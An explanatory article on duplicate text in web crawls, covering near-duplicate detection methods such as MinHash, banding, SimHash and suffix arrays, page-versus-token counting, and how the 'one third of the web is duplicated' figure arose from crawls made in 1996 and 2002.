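# Duplicate text in web crawls and its effect on estimates of remaining training data

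## What counts as duplicate text on the web

Duplicate text is text that appears more than once in a collection of web pages. Every large crawl contains a lot of it. A crawler is a program that downloads a page and then the pages it links to, and nothing in that procedure prevents it from storing the same words twice. The copies are mostly a nuisance for search engines, but they cause errors in estimates of how much human writing remains for training language models. The natural way to make such an estimate is to count the text in a crawl, and a plain count includes every copy. The questions are then how many of a crawl's tokens are distinct and how much that number changes forecasts of when the text will run out.

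A token is the unit of text that a language model reads, either a word or part of one. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) equate one token to around 0.8 of an English word. They call the total amount of public human text that developers could train on the data stock, and they forecast that training datasets will grow to about that size between 2026 and 2032.

Most open training corpora, and that forecast too, use data from Common Crawl, a foundation that has scanned the public web regularly since 2008 and publishes each scan, or snapshot, as an open archive. The August 2026 snapshot was collected over two weeks and contains 2.14 billion pages. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports that 0.7 billion of the addresses were new to the archive, so roughly two thirds of the pages came from addresses that Common Crawl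 had already fetched. Common Crawl describes each snapshot as a sample of the web. Pooling many snapshots covers more of the web but also adds more copies of the pages already collected.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports 194.9 billion page captures in the whole archive, 58% of which yield at least 500 characters of usable text. A capture is one download of one address. There are fewer distinct addresses than captures, and neither count gives the number of distinct texts.

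### How copies arise

Some duplicate text comes from mirrors, sites that deliberately reproduce a substantial part of another site, page for page, under addresses with the same endings. Organisations set them up to spread traffic over several servers or to offer the same material under another brand, and universities used to keep their own copies of the Unix manuals. In *On the Evolution of Clusters of Near-Duplicate Web Pages*, Fetterly, Manasse and Najork crawled about 150 million pages every week for eleven weeks from November 2002 and grouped pages they judged to be duplicates into clusters. They found unexpectedly many clusters of around 100 pages. Over 90% of the clusters with exactly 108 pages came from copies of Tucows, a directory of free and trial software carried by about 100 different web servers.

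News articles are copied in a similar way, but one at a time. A report from the Associated Press appears on the sites of its client papers, often without the credit line or the last few paragraphs. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) took a random sample of 200,000 English articles from CC-News, a news collection covering 2017 to 2019, and found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of them. The true share is probably higher, since the sample held only about 28% of the collection and must have missed many articles' copies. The paper also labelled 150 of the matched pairs, using an AI assistant to draft the labels. Of these, 52 were agency stories, 40 came from outlets with the same owner and 22 were licensed material such as columns. In another 27, the software had matched login pages, paywall notices and other shared boilerplate instead of copied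 articles.

Template pages are harder to judge. A program fills the same frame with a different name or number each time, and a single site can produce hundreds of thousands of them. One cluster in the 2002 crawl consisted of 201,869 storefronts of an online health-food retailer, identical except for the name of the franchisee. A search engine could safely index one of those and ignore the rest. The Tucows download pages also differed only in the name of the program on offer, but Fetterly and colleagues considered that name the most relevant part of the page. Removing exact copies leaves template pages in place. C4, a widely used training corpus, contains no two identical documents, yet *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found clusters of near-identical pages in it from a reverse phone lookup site, one page per telephone number.

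Boilerplate is standard text that site owners or their software repeat wherever they need it. OSCAR, another web corpus, holds many copies of the help page that comes with the forum software phpBB. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on an open language model, found that clusters of 1,000 or more near-duplicates usually held disclaimers, terms and conditions, and similar text. Small clusters tended to hold successive versions of a single document, such as a staff list updated over the years.

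One page can also have several addresses. An article in Search Engine Journal describes a site owner who found one of his own pages in Common Crawl under an address containing a newsletter's tracking code, because the crawler had reached the page through that newsletter. If the crawler later finds the plain address, it will store the same article as a second page. Publishers can prevent the confusion by declaring a preferred address, called the canonical link, in the page's code. *Automating, Operationalizing and Productizing Journalistic Article Analysis* (2017) reports that many leave it out or let their software fill in whatever address the visitor used.

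Finally, crawlers revisit pages, which may well be the largest source of copies in an archive that pools snapshots. The clearest measurement comes from *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, in which Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) collected articles by state-run and public news outlets from FineWeb, a training corpus deduplicated within each snapshot but not between snapshots. Keeping only the latest version from each address reduced their English articles from 79 million to 21 million, so almost three quarters had been repeat visits. They checked 3,000 articles with repeated addresses and found that 59% were identical, while the rest differed slightly in header, footer or layout. News articles seldom change after publication, and the ratio for the web at large could be quite different. Common Crawl (2026) also reports that its crawler gradually reduces how often it fetches pages that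 rarely change, which limits this kind of copy.

### Exact, near, partial and semantic duplicates

An exact duplicate is a page or passage whose text is identical to another's. Whether two texts count as identical depends on what one compares. An extra space or a new date in the footer is enough to make them different to a computer. Common Crawl measures the overlap between its monthly snapshots with digests, short fingerprints of each page's content. It finds an overlap of the same order as the estimate's 1% error, even though the archive consists largely of repeat visits. This is probably because the digest covers the page as the server sent it, including all its code and advertising, some of which changes on nearly every visit.

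Compare only the readable text and the picture changes completely. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on another open language model, describes how its developers pooled 104 Common Crawl snapshots, extracted the text, filtered it and then looked for documents with identical text. Exact copies made up 67% of the pool, and removing them took it from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion. (Comparing snapshots two at a time is not the same as pooling 104 of them, so the two results do not contradict each other. But most of the gap surely comes from what went into the comparison.)

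A near-duplicate is a page whose text overlaps another's above a chosen threshold. The usual measure of overlap is Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct short word sequences two pages share divided by the number of distinct sequences across the two pages. The choice of threshold hardly matters for news. When Metales and colleagues raise it from 0.5 to 0.7, the share of CC-News articles with a near-copy falls only from 19.9% to 17.4%.

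Grouping duplicates is also difficult because two pages can each be similar to a third without being as similar to each other. *Genealogical Trees on the Web* (Baeza-Yates, Pereira and Ziviani, 2008) gives the example of a page A that shares 70% of its content with B, which shares 70% with C, while A and C share perhaps only 40%. There is no right answer to whether all three belong in one cluster. In practice the problem seems modest, at least for news. Of the 4,974 clusters with three or more articles in CC-News, 5% contained a pair with similarity below the threshold of 0.6, and none contained a pair below 0.3.

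Partial duplicates share a passage and differ in the rest. If a blogger copies three paragraphs from a newspaper and adds ten of her own, the two pages fall well short of any threshold for near-duplicates. Baeza-Yates and colleagues compared yearly crawls of the Chilean web and counted a new text as derived if it shared at least 20% of its content with an older one. They estimated that 23.7% of new texts were derived. Observed matches with older Chilean and Spanish pages account for around 13% of new texts. The rest of the estimate is extrapolated to other Spanish-speaking countries by number of host names, so the total could be off by a good deal.

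Semantic duplicates convey the same content in different words or another language, so comparing words does not find them. Metales and colleagues took 200 articles and made two versions of each, one trimmed the way a newspaper trims agency copy and one rewritten by a language model with every fact kept. Their software linked 92% of the trimmed versions to the originals and none of the rewritten ones.

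These kinds of duplicate are not always easy to tell apart. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a corpus of Polish texts from before 1918, mentions books that exist both as a clean modern transcription and as a machine-read scan in the old spelling. The wording is the same, but the two versions have so few letter-for-letter matches that the usual methods miss them. Template pages are also hard to classify. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports clusters of up to hundreds of thousands of documents, including tax-rate pages for different jurisdictions and salary calculators for each state, and classes them as semantically equivalent. That label is hard to accept as a description of what the pages convey, since tax rates differ between states, but it is more plausible as a judgement about how little a language model gains from the ten-thousandth such page.

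### Counting pages and counting tokens

Even when everyone agrees on which pages are duplicates, the share of duplicates depends on how they are counted. Suppose four pages out of ten carry the same text, and each of the other six has a unique text. Four pages have at least one duplicate in the collection, so the share with a copy is 40%. Deduplication would keep one of the four and remove the other three, so the redundant share is 30%. The redundant share is always smaller than the share with a copy, unless both are zero.

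In the first week of the 2002 crawl, 57.3 million of 150.8 million pages (38%) had a near-duplicate. These pages formed 13.3 million clusters, so keeping one page from each would leave 44.0 million redundant pages, or 29.2% of the total. A figure like the often-quoted one third is hard to interpret without knowing which of these two shares it measures.

Both shares are fractions of pages, but a data stock is measured in tokens. The ten pages contain 6,800 words (four pages of 200 and six of 1,000). Removing three copies of the short text removes 600 words, about 9% of the total, and leaves 6,200 words of distinct text. Applying the 30% to the word count would give an estimate of only 4,760.

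The error can also run the other way. Let the four identical pages carry 1,000 words each and the six different ones 200 each. The share with a copy is still 40% and the redundant share of pages still 30%, but now 3,000 of 5,200 words are redundant, or 58%. What connects the two ways of counting is length:

redundant share of tokens = redundant share of pages × (average length of a redundant page ÷ average length of all pages)

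In the original example that is 30% × 200 ÷ 680, which gives the 9% again.

Duplicates on the web vary in length, so their share of pages can differ from their share of tokens. One of the largest clusters in the 2002 crawl consisted of 92,629 pages with no content except the title "Untitled document". These pages add 92,629 to a page count but almost nothing to a token count. In the Polish corpus, the duplicates were longer than the average document. Its makers removed 418 of 298,102 documents as surplus copies, which accounted for 0.14% of the documents but 0.225% of the bytes. They were typically repeated scans of the same volume or newspaper issue.

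Partial duplicates widen the gap further because removing them barely changes the number of pages. After removing whole-document copies, *Olmo 3* searched the remaining text for repeated passages of 500 bytes or more and cut the surplus occurrences. This removed 14% of the text but reduced the number of documents only from 9.8 to 9.7 billion.

Once the redundant share is in tokens, the basic correction takes one line:

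unique stock = raw stock × (1 − redundant share of tokens)

If 30% of a raw stock of 100 trillion tokens is redundant, 70 trillion remain. Errors in this calculation mostly come from the choice of redundant share, which has to describe the same collection as the raw stock. Counting each address once removed almost three quarters of the state-media articles, but that share was measured on an archive of pooled snapshots. An estimate of the raw stock that starts from the number of different addresses on the web already excludes repeat visits, so subtracting them would remove text that was never counted.

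## How near-duplicates are found among billions of pages

Exact duplicates take little computation to find, even in a very large crawl. A program turns the text of each page into a short number called a hash and sorts the hashes, which puts identical texts next to each other. Near-duplicates are much harder to find because two texts that differ by one comma have unrelated hashes, so sorting leaves them far apart.

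Finding near-duplicates by comparing every page with every other page would take n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n pages, or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ for the 2.14 billion pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 snapshot. A thousand computers that each made a million comparisons a second would need 73 years, and twice as many pages would take four times as long.

If every page were compared with every other, nearly all the pairs would have nothing in common. The standard procedure skips those pairs by reducing each page to a short signature and comparing only pages whose signatures partly match.

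### From a page to its shingles

The first step is to extract the readable text from each page's code. Some extractors keep everything a visitor would see, while others try to keep only the main text and drop menus, headers and advertisements. Dropping these should make it easier to match copies of the same article on sites with different page designs.

Extracting the main text of pages before comparing them can expose duplicates, but it can also hide them. In *The Impact of Main Content Extraction on Near-Duplicate Detection*, Fröbe, Hagen and colleagues (2021) compared 186,819 pairs of pages from ClueWeb, a family of crawls made for research. Both pages in a pair declared the same canonical link, so they should have had much the same content. About 15.6% of the pairs were identical when the full text was compared. That figure rose to 55% when the main text was extracted with Boilerpipe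 and 39% with Trafilatura. But Boilerpipe left 26% of the pairs with no overlap and Trafilatura left 27%, often because the extractor had picked out the wrong part of a page.

The researchers then labelled 900 pairs by hand. Comparing full texts gave higher precision (the share of reported matches that are correct), while comparing text extracted by Boilerpipe or Trafilatura gave higher recall (the share of true matches that the program finds). In the 400 pairs chosen because extraction had changed their similarity most, comparing full texts almost always gave the right answer, and Trafilatura did worst. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) chose Trafilatura for the large training corpus described in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, and Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) chose it for the one in *The FineWeb Datasets*. Two teams could start from the same crawl and get different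 shares of duplicates only because they extracted the text differently.

Next, the program cuts the text into shingles, overlapping sequences of a fixed number of words. With three-word shingles, "the ferry to the island leaves at nine" becomes "the ferry to", "ferry to the" and so on up to "leaves at nine", six in all. If another page has "ten" instead of "nine", the two share five of their seven distinct shingles, so their Jaccard similarity is 5/7, or 0.71. If the other page has "mainland" instead of "island", the similarity drops to 3/9, or 0.33, because a word in the middle of the sentence appears in three shingles.

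Real pages are longer, and most pipelines use five-word shingles. On a page of 1,000 words, one changed word alters at most five of the 996 shingles, so the similarity stays at 0.99. About 22 changed words scattered over the page lower it to 0.8, but if the changed words are all in one block, it takes more than 100. This matters a lot for template pages, which tend to differ in only one place.

Similarity thresholds are hard to compare between corpora because the shingles differ, so a similarity of 0.8 can mean different degrees of overlap. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), on Somali web text, uses three-word shingles. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), on multilingual training data, uses five-character sequences. Unrelated texts in the same language share these far more often than they share five-word sequences.

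### Why two MinHash values agree

A page has almost as many shingles as words, too many to store and compare for billions of pages. MinHash replaces them with a fixed number of values. A hash function assigns each shingle a number that looks random but is always the same for that shingle, and the program keeps only the smallest number from each page.

When the distinct shingles of two pages are pooled, one shingle has the smallest number. If both pages contain that shingle, it is the minimum for both. Otherwise, the page without it has a larger minimum, and the two values differ. Every shingle in the pool is equally likely to have the smallest number, so the probability that the minimums agree is the number of shared shingles divided by the number of distinct shingles in the pool, which is the Jaccard similarity. For the two sentences ending in "nine" and "ten", it is five in seven.

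The derivation requires hash functions that give every shingle in a set an equal chance of having the smallest hash value. Broder, Charikar, Frieze and Mitzenmacher called this property min-wise independence and studied which families of functions have it. They were interested in the property because the near-duplicate filter in AltaVista, an early search engine, relied on it.

Comparing one value per page gives little information, because the two values either match or do not. The program therefore repeats the procedure with k different hash functions, and the share of values that match estimates the Jaccard similarity J. The standard error of this estimate is √(J(1 − J)/k). *SomaliWeb v1* uses 64 functions, so for two pages with a true similarity of 0.5, the estimate is typically off by about 0.06. With 9,000 functions, the error would be about 0.005.

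### Comparing only the likely pairs

Signatures make each comparison faster but leave the number of comparisons unchanged. Banding reduces that number by dividing each signature into r bands of b values and filing the page under the contents of each band. Two pages become a candidate pair only if they agree on every value in at least one band.

The detection probability follows in four steps. Two pages with similarity s agree on any one value with probability s. They agree on all b values of a band with probability s^b. They fail to match in that band with probability 1 − s^b, and in all r bands with probability (1 − s^b)^r. So the chance that they match somewhere is

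P = 1 − (1 − s^b)^r

FineWeb uses 14 bands of 8 MinHash values and flags two pages as near-duplicates if all 8 values match in at least one band. For pages with similarity s = 0.75, a given band matches with probability s^8, or 0.100. The probability that none of the 14 bands matches is 0.900^14, or 0.228, so the program detects 77% of such pairs. At s = 0.8 it detects 92%.

Other pipelines use very different settings. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, used 450 bands of 20 hashes, and RefinedWeb later used the same values. The table applies the formula to four settings.

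| Bands and values per band | Values per page | s = 0.5 | s = 0.7 | s = 0.75 | s = 0.8 | s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 × 8 (FineWeb) | 112 | 5% | 56% | 77% | 92% | >99.9% |
| 450 × 20 (Lee and colleagues) | 9,000 | <0.1% | 30% | 76% | 99.5% | >99.9% |
| 8 × 8 (*Wieszcz-XIX*) | 64 | 3% | 38% | 57% | 77% | 99% |
| 16 × 4 (*SomaliWeb v1*) | 64 | 64% | 99% | 99.8% | >99.9% | >99.9% |

The first two settings perform almost the same at 0.75, but 450 bands of 20 separate the pairs above that point from those below it much more sharply. The price is 80 times as many values to compute and store. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues decided that the savings were worth the extra uncertainty near the threshold. (The RefinedWeb paper describes its setting the other way round, as 20 bands of 450. That must be a slip, since even pages with a similarity of 0.99 would then match only one time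 in five.)

*SomaliWeb v1* sets its bands loosely enough to catch nearly two thirds of pairs with a Jaccard similarity of 0.5. (The paper reports 63%, and 98% for pairs at 0.8, slightly less than its formula gives.) Treating every pair that shares a band as duplicates would therefore produce many false matches, so the program computes the exact Jaccard similarity of each candidate pair and discards those below 0.8.

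FineWeb counts any two pages that share a band as duplicates without then checking their similarity, so it matches more than half of the pairs with a similarity of 0.7. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* uses the same 14 bands of 8 but then estimates the similarity from all 112 values and requires more than 0.8, which would rule out nearly all pairs at 0.7. Two corpora with identical MinHash settings can therefore have quite different definitions of a duplicate.

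The last step is to join the matched pairs into clusters and keep one page from each. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which describes a corpus of European Portuguese, did this with Datatrove, an open-source library by the makers of FineWeb. Datatrove can also keep every page and record which cluster it belongs to and how large that cluster is. This output is more useful for measuring duplication, because the share of pages that have a copy and the share that are redundant can both be calculated from the cluster sizes.

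Clustering also makes up for many missed pairs. A page with ten near-copies only has to match one of them to join the cluster, so it will probably be included even if each pair has only a 77% chance of being detected. Missed duplicates should therefore be concentrated in the smallest clusters. In C4, Lee and colleagues found 1.8 million clusters of just two pages, which made up most of the near-duplicate clusters.

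### What other methods catch and miss

Hashing the whole text finds only exact duplicates. Hashing part of it can also catch some near-duplicates, but it introduces strange errors. For RealNews, a corpus of news articles, two articles counted as duplicates if their first 100 characters matched. Lee and colleagues found a Reuters report about motorcycles in the corpus twice, because one site had put a photo caption in front of it.

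SimHash, based on a method by Moses Charikar, produces a fingerprint in which similar pages have similar bits. It gives every word a fixed random row of +1s and −1s, adds up the rows of all the words on a page, column by column, and records a 1 where the total is positive and a 0 elsewhere. Replacing a few words rarely changes the sign of a total, so the fingerprints of near-duplicates differ in only a few bits. Fröbe and colleagues describe a tool that uses 64-bit fingerprints and counts pages as near-duplicates if at most three bits differ.

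The program can avoid comparing all pairs of fingerprints by cutting each one into pieces. If two fingerprints differ in at most 11 bits and each is cut into 12 pieces, at least one piece must be the same in both, so only pages that share a piece need a full comparison.

SimHash accounts for how often a word occurs but ignores word order. MinHash with shingles accounts for local word order but counts a repeated shingle only once. As a result, the two methods tend to make errors on different pages.

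Neither method is good at finding partial duplicates. If a 1,000-word page contains all of a 500-word page, the Jaccard similarity of the two is only about 0.5. *Wieszcz-XIX* deduplicated its Polish corpus with MinHash at a threshold of 0.8, then tested 2,944 sampled documents for overlap with the rest of the corpus. In 180 of them, about 6%, at least half of the text also appeared elsewhere in the corpus.

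A program can use a suffix array to find the passages that partial duplicates share. A suffix is the part of a text from some position to the end. The suffixes of "banana", in alphabetical order, are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". The suffixes "ana" and "anana" are neighbours because both begin with "ana", the longest passage that occurs twice. To search a corpus, the program joins all the documents into one text, sorts its suffixes and looks for neighbours that begin with the same long sequence.

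Lee and colleagues set the minimum length at 50 tokens. They had inspected matches of 25 tokens, found no false ones and doubled the number to be safe. The method turned up a 61-word sentence about wedding designs that occurs 61,036 times in C4's training data. But building the array for C4 took almost 12 hours on a machine with 96 processor cores, and the whole corpus had to fit in its memory.

A suffix array misses template pages with a changed name or date every few words, because no unbroken stretch of matching text reaches the 50-token minimum. It also can't find duplicates among texts shorter than that, which excluded 90% of the texts in a benchmark of single sentences from news articles. On ordinary web pages, MinHash and suffix arrays find many of the same duplicates. Of the documents that MinHash removed from C4, 77% also contained a repeated passage of 50 tokens. RefinedWeb uses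 MinHash first, then a suffix array on what is left.

A Bloom filter needs even fewer computing resources. It is a long row of bits, all initially zero. For each word sequence, several hash functions pick positions in the row. If the bits there are all ones already, the program treats the sequence as a repeat. Otherwise, it sets them to one. This method never misses a repeated sequence, but it can wrongly flag a new one if other sequences have already set the same bits.

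*FLUX* (2026) ran one Bloom filter over filtered text from two late-2025 Common Crawl snapshots and reduced it from 602 billion tokens to 398 billion, a loss of about 34%. The paper also tested the filter at target rates of false repeats from one in ten trillion to one in ten. When the filter had too few bits for each sequence, it began to delete unique text. An estimate of the redundant share from such a filter would be too high, and the error couldn't be detected from the output. A Bloom filter also doesn't store where it saw a sequence before. It can therefore be used to estimate the redundant share, but not to group copies into clusters, which are needed to calculate the share of text that has a copy.

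### How often the matches are right

Monika Henzinger, then at Google, ran the best-known test of these methods on a real crawl. *Finding Near-Duplicate Web Pages* (Henzinger 2006) reports the results of two algorithms on 1.6 billion pages, from which exact duplicates had already been removed. One was an early form of MinHash with eight-word shingles. It computed 84 values per page, grouped them into six bands of 14 and required two matching bands. The other was SimHash with 384 bits, of which 372 had to agree. Both stored 48 bytes per page, and Henzinger chose the SimHash threshold so that the two would find about the same number of correct pairs.

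A human evaluator judged random samples of 1,910 pairs of pages matched by MinHash and 1,872 matched by SimHash. A match was correct if the pages differed only in things like a timestamp, a visitor count or a web address, or if they were entry pages to the same site. It was wrong if the main item was different, such as the product on a shopping page.

| | MinHash | SimHash |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, all pairs | 0.38 | 0.50 |
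| Precision, pages on the same site | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Precision, pages on different sites | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Share of pairs on the same site | 92% | 74% |

MinHash and SimHash both did well on pairs of pages from different sites and badly on pairs from the same site. SimHash's overall precision was higher mostly because a larger share of its pairs came from different sites. Its score was also lowered by pairs that the evaluator couldn't decide, many of which were forms with different values filled in. If all undecided pairs counted as correct, precision would be 0.68 for SimHash and 0.42 for MinHash.

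Most errors came from template pages, but the algorithms failed on different kinds. Two databases, one of genetic sequences and one of historic sites in Herefordshire, accounted for 28% of the pairs that MinHash returned. Their pages differed in one block of roughly 10 to 30 consecutive words, which leaves most shingles intact. SimHash returned almost none of these pairs. It wrongly matched pages from a British business directory, which differed in one to five scattered words out of about 1,000, including the phone number. MinHash returned none of those pairs in the sample.

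Henzinger ran MinHash first and kept only pairs that were also fairly similar by SimHash. This raised precision to 0.79 and retained 79% of the correct pairs. Requiring a third matching band instead would have raised precision to only 0.56 and found fewer correct pairs.

The precision figures count pairs of pages, so they don't show that most of the near-duplicate pages in such a crawl are false matches. A family of a thousand template pages that all match each other forms 499,500 pairs, whereas an article copied once forms one. False matches also have a limited effect on the share of pages with a copy, because only 1.7% to 2.2% of pages had any match after exact duplicates were removed. Henzinger couldn't measure recall, because nobody knows the true number of near-duplicates among 1.6 billion pages.

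Her definition of an error also suits a search engine better than a count of training data. A search engine that drops a page about one gene because it resembles a page about another loses something a user might want. But the pages in the genetic database had 200 to 400 words, of which 10 to 30 differed, so at least 85% of the text was repeated. Removing the second page therefore gives a more accurate estimate of the number of distinct tokens than keeping it.

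### A current pipeline

Modern pipelines run several of these methods in sequence, from the one that needs the least computation to the most exact. For example, the company Reflection started with 245 billion web pages from commercial suppliers and Common Crawl for its open-weight language model Beam (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). It extracted the text of each page, computed a hash of it and kept one page for each distinct hash. This removed 60% of the pages as exact duplicates and left 97 billion documents.

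They then divided the documents into mathematics, code, science and engineering, other English text, and other languages, and searched each group for near-duplicates. MinHash with banding proposed candidate pairs. For each pair the program calculated the edit distance, the number of tokens it would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. If the texts were similar enough, it removed the one with the lower rank, based on source and quality. Outside the non-English group, this reduced the text from 111.0 trillion tokens to 52.7 trillion, a drop of 52.6%. The drop was smallest for mathematics, at 36.0%, and largest for general English text, at 53.4%. (The 60% is a share of pages and the 52.6% a share of tokens, so it isn't possible to multiply them into a single redundant share.)

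Edit distance is slow but takes the order of the whole text into account, so it removes pairs that MinHash matched by chance and pairs that share many shingles in a different arrangement. It is much less useful against template pages, because their wording really is similar. Lee and colleagues, who had a similar final check, define edit similarity as one minus the edit distance divided by the length of the longer text, and they required a score above 0.8. Two 300-word pages that differ in 20 words score 0.93. The C4 pairs that scored almost exactly 0.8 included parking offers near two different restaurants and price comparisons for different procedures at two hospitals.

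Reflection's developers prioritize recall and speed and say they accept some false positives. For very repetitive clusters and very long documents, the program sometimes skips the edit distance and removes pages by rank alone. This is reasonable for a training corpus, where losing some unique text does little harm, but it slightly inflates the 52.6% estimate of how much was redundant. Missed duplicates lower the estimate, and the report does not quantify either error.

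### Chains, short pages and thresholds

A cluster can include two pages that are each similar to a third page but not to each other. Pugh and Henzinger accept this in *Detecting duplicate and near-duplicate files*, a patent assigned to Google, and FineWeb does the same. *Olmo 3* instead uses the actual Jaccard similarity to remove false matches after joining the pairs.

Deduplication keeps one page per cluster, so a single false match that joins two clusters removes only one page too many, however large the clusters are. Long chains of matches do more damage. In a large family of template pages, each page may be similar enough to match the next while the first and last have little in common, and deduplication will still keep only one. The largest cluster that Lee and colleagues found in C4 had 250,933 pages.

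Short pages can lead to both missed duplicates and false matches. A text of twelve words has only eight five-word shingles. Changing one word in the middle alters five of them and reduces the similarity to 0.23, so the program will treat two practically identical notices as different. A text of four words has no five-word shingles. An extractor that fails to find the main text may leave only a cookie notice or an error message, which makes unrelated pages look like duplicates. One of the C4 matches consisted of two arithmetic puzzles that sites use to keep out bots, with different numbers to add. Pugh and Henzinger suggest ignoring documents of 50 words or fewer. In a crawl full of error messages, this can considerably change the share of pages counted as duplicates, but it will hardly affect the share of tokens.

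The choice of threshold matters more when many pairs have similarity scores close to it. Lee and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9 on C4 and found few pairs near either, which agrees with the small effect in CC-News. The threshold could matter far more in a collection with more template pages, because pages that share a template can have almost any similarity score, depending on how much of their text the template supplies.

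The number of hashes and the way the data is divided also affect how many duplicates are found. For RefinedWeb, Penedo and colleagues found that using fewer hashes, such as the 10 per document used for The Pile, an earlier corpus, removed fewer duplicates. They also lacked the computing power to search all their data at once, so they divided it into 100 parts, each with a hundredth of every snapshot. A text with a large number of copies had some in every part, so the search still found duplicates of it, but one copy could survive in each part, up to 100 in all. If a text had only two copies, the chance that both were in the same part, where the search could match them, was about one in 100. The team caught many of the remaining repeats by removing pages whose addresses they had already kept from earlier parts, but this would have missed a copy at a different address.

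## Where the figure of one third comes from

The claim that a third of the web is duplicate text goes back to two crawls, one from 1996 and one from 2002. In both, about 29% of the pages were redundant and about 40% had a copy. "One third" is a loose rounding of either number.

### The AltaVista crawl of 1996

The older measurement is in *Syntactic Clustering of the Web* (1997), by Broder, Glassman and colleagues. They wanted to help people find a page again after its address had changed, and to stop search results from filling up with versions of the same page. The count of duplicates was a by-product and takes up only a few lines near the end of the paper.

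The study used 30 million pages, about 150 gigabytes, that AltaVista's crawler had collected in April 1996. It split each page into ten-word shingles, kept one shingle in 25, and put any two pages with an estimated similarity of at least 50% in the same cluster. It ignored shingles that occurred on more than 1,000 pages, because nearly all of them were generated by software and could make unrelated pages look alike.

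This produced 3.6 million clusters containing 12.3 million pages. So 41% of all the pages had a copy, and keeping one page per cluster would have removed 8.7 million, or 29%. Neither percentage appears in the paper, nor does the figure of one third. In 2.1 million of the clusters, all the pages were identical, so at least 3.2 million of the redundant pages were exact duplicates.

The method probably missed some near-duplicates among short pages. Fetterly and colleagues later pointed out that this kind of sampling can leave a very short page with no shingles.

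### The crawl of 2002

Fetterly, Manasse and Najork used data from PageTurner, a project that measured how much web pages change from week to week. Its crawler started at Yahoo's home page in late November 2002, followed links until it had about 150 million pages, and then fetched the same addresses every week for eleven weeks.

The crawler stored 84 MinHash values for each page, computed from five-word shingles. These values were later grouped into six bands of 14, which the paper calls supershingles. Two pages counted as very similar if at least two of their six supershingles matched. If the true similarity is 0.95, each supershingle matches with probability 0.95^14, or about 0.49, and at least two of the six match almost 90% of the time. At a similarity of 0.8, at least two match only 2.6% of the time.

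The 2002 test is much stricter than the one from 1996. On a page of 1,000 words, about 33 scattered word changes bring the similarity in ten-word shingles down to the 1996 threshold of 50%, but about ten give the 2002 test an even chance of missing the copy. The two studies still found almost the same redundant share. That is partly a coincidence, since applying the 1996 threshold to the 2002 crawl would surely have turned up more duplicates.

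By this test, 38% of the first week's pages had a near-duplicate and 29.2% were redundant. The researchers then repeated the clustering and required all six supershingles to agree, which indicates a similarity above 99%. By that stricter standard, 45.5 million pages (30.2%) had a copy and 33.5 million (22.2%) were redundant. Virtually identical pages therefore accounted for about three quarters of the redundancy.

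The 22.2% figure is also more reliable. When Henzinger tested a close variant of this method on Google's pages, a human evaluator judged only 24% of the pairs with exactly two matching supershingles to be near-duplicates, but 85% of the pairs with six. Many of the rejected pairs were template pages, and such pages probably account for much of the gap between 22.2% and 29.2%.

### What the clusters contained

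The average cluster had 4.3 pages. The number of clusters fell with size roughly as a power law with an exponent of 2.5, so clusters of 1,000 pages were about 300 times rarer than clusters of 100.

The largest cluster contained 921,374 pornographic pages spread over 6,286 host names but served by only three machines. Three others among the twenty largest clusters were also pornography. Ten consisted of directory pages from a family of sites with names like 100topauto and 100topgolf, each run from one or two machines. The login page of CitySearch, a city guide, appeared under 84,421 addresses, and the storefronts of the health-food retailer formed the third-largest cluster. Most of these pages exist because software could produce them with almost no effort, and a crawler that caps the number of pages per machine would not have collected so many.

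The twenty largest clusters together held 2.7 million pages, only about 6% of all the redundant ones. The other 94% were in smaller clusters, which the paper describes in much less detail.

In 17 of the twenty clusters, Fetterly and colleagues found no meaningful differences between the pages. The other three contained 428,701 Tucows pages, which differed meaningfully only in the name of the software. The Tucows clusters dropped out of the top twenty under the stricter test, so the researchers recommended that test to search engines.

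The clusters changed little over the following ten weeks. For most cluster sizes, between 78% and 95% of the pages that were together in the first week were still together later. The share dipped in the third week, when a disk failure destroyed the data for a quarter of the hosts. Most of the losses seem to have come from pages going offline. The 29.2% was therefore not an accident of one week. But the crawler kept returning to the same addresses, so the study measured one sample eleven times and could not measure how many copies new pages added.

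### How 29% became a third

The rounding started with Fetterly and colleagues, who wrote in 2003 that Broder's group had found "roughly one third" of pages to be near-duplicates of other pages. In their own abstract, they write that 29.2% of all web pages are very similar to other pages, but that wording describes the share of pages with a copy, which was 38%. In the conclusion, they correctly describe the redundant share as pages that duplicate something in the rest of the collection, but they put it at about 28% without explaining the difference.

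Two years later, *Detecting Phrase-Level Duplication on the World Wide Web*, by the same researchers (Fetterly, Manasse and Najork), cited both studies for the statement that roughly a third of the web's pages nearly duplicate pages in the other two thirds. This figure refers to the redundant share, and it is about four percentage points higher than either study supports.

Other papers confused the share of pages that have a copy with the share that are redundant. Between Broder's crawl and the crawl of 2002, the share with a copy fell from 41% to 38% and the redundant share hardly changed. Henzinger listed the 41% alongside the 2002 crawl's redundant share of 29.2%, which makes duplication appear to have fallen by more than a quarter. In 2021, Fröbe and colleagues still gave 30% as the current share of near-duplicates among web pages, citing the 2002 crawl.

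The 2005 paper contains a second "third", which is easy to confuse with the first. After removing near-duplicate pages, the researchers looked for five-word phrases that occurred in the samples of at least five remaining pages. In 44% of the pages from 2002 and 29% of those from a newer crawl, at least half of the sampled phrases were of this kind. The researchers summarized this as about a third of pages having more replicated than original content. Much of the replicated content was boilerplate. The most common phrases were runs of numbers and letters, and less common ones included forum notices such as "powered by phpbb 2 0" and alphabetical lists of US states. One can't add this third to the first, because it is a share of the pages left after deduplication.

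### The same test on other crawls

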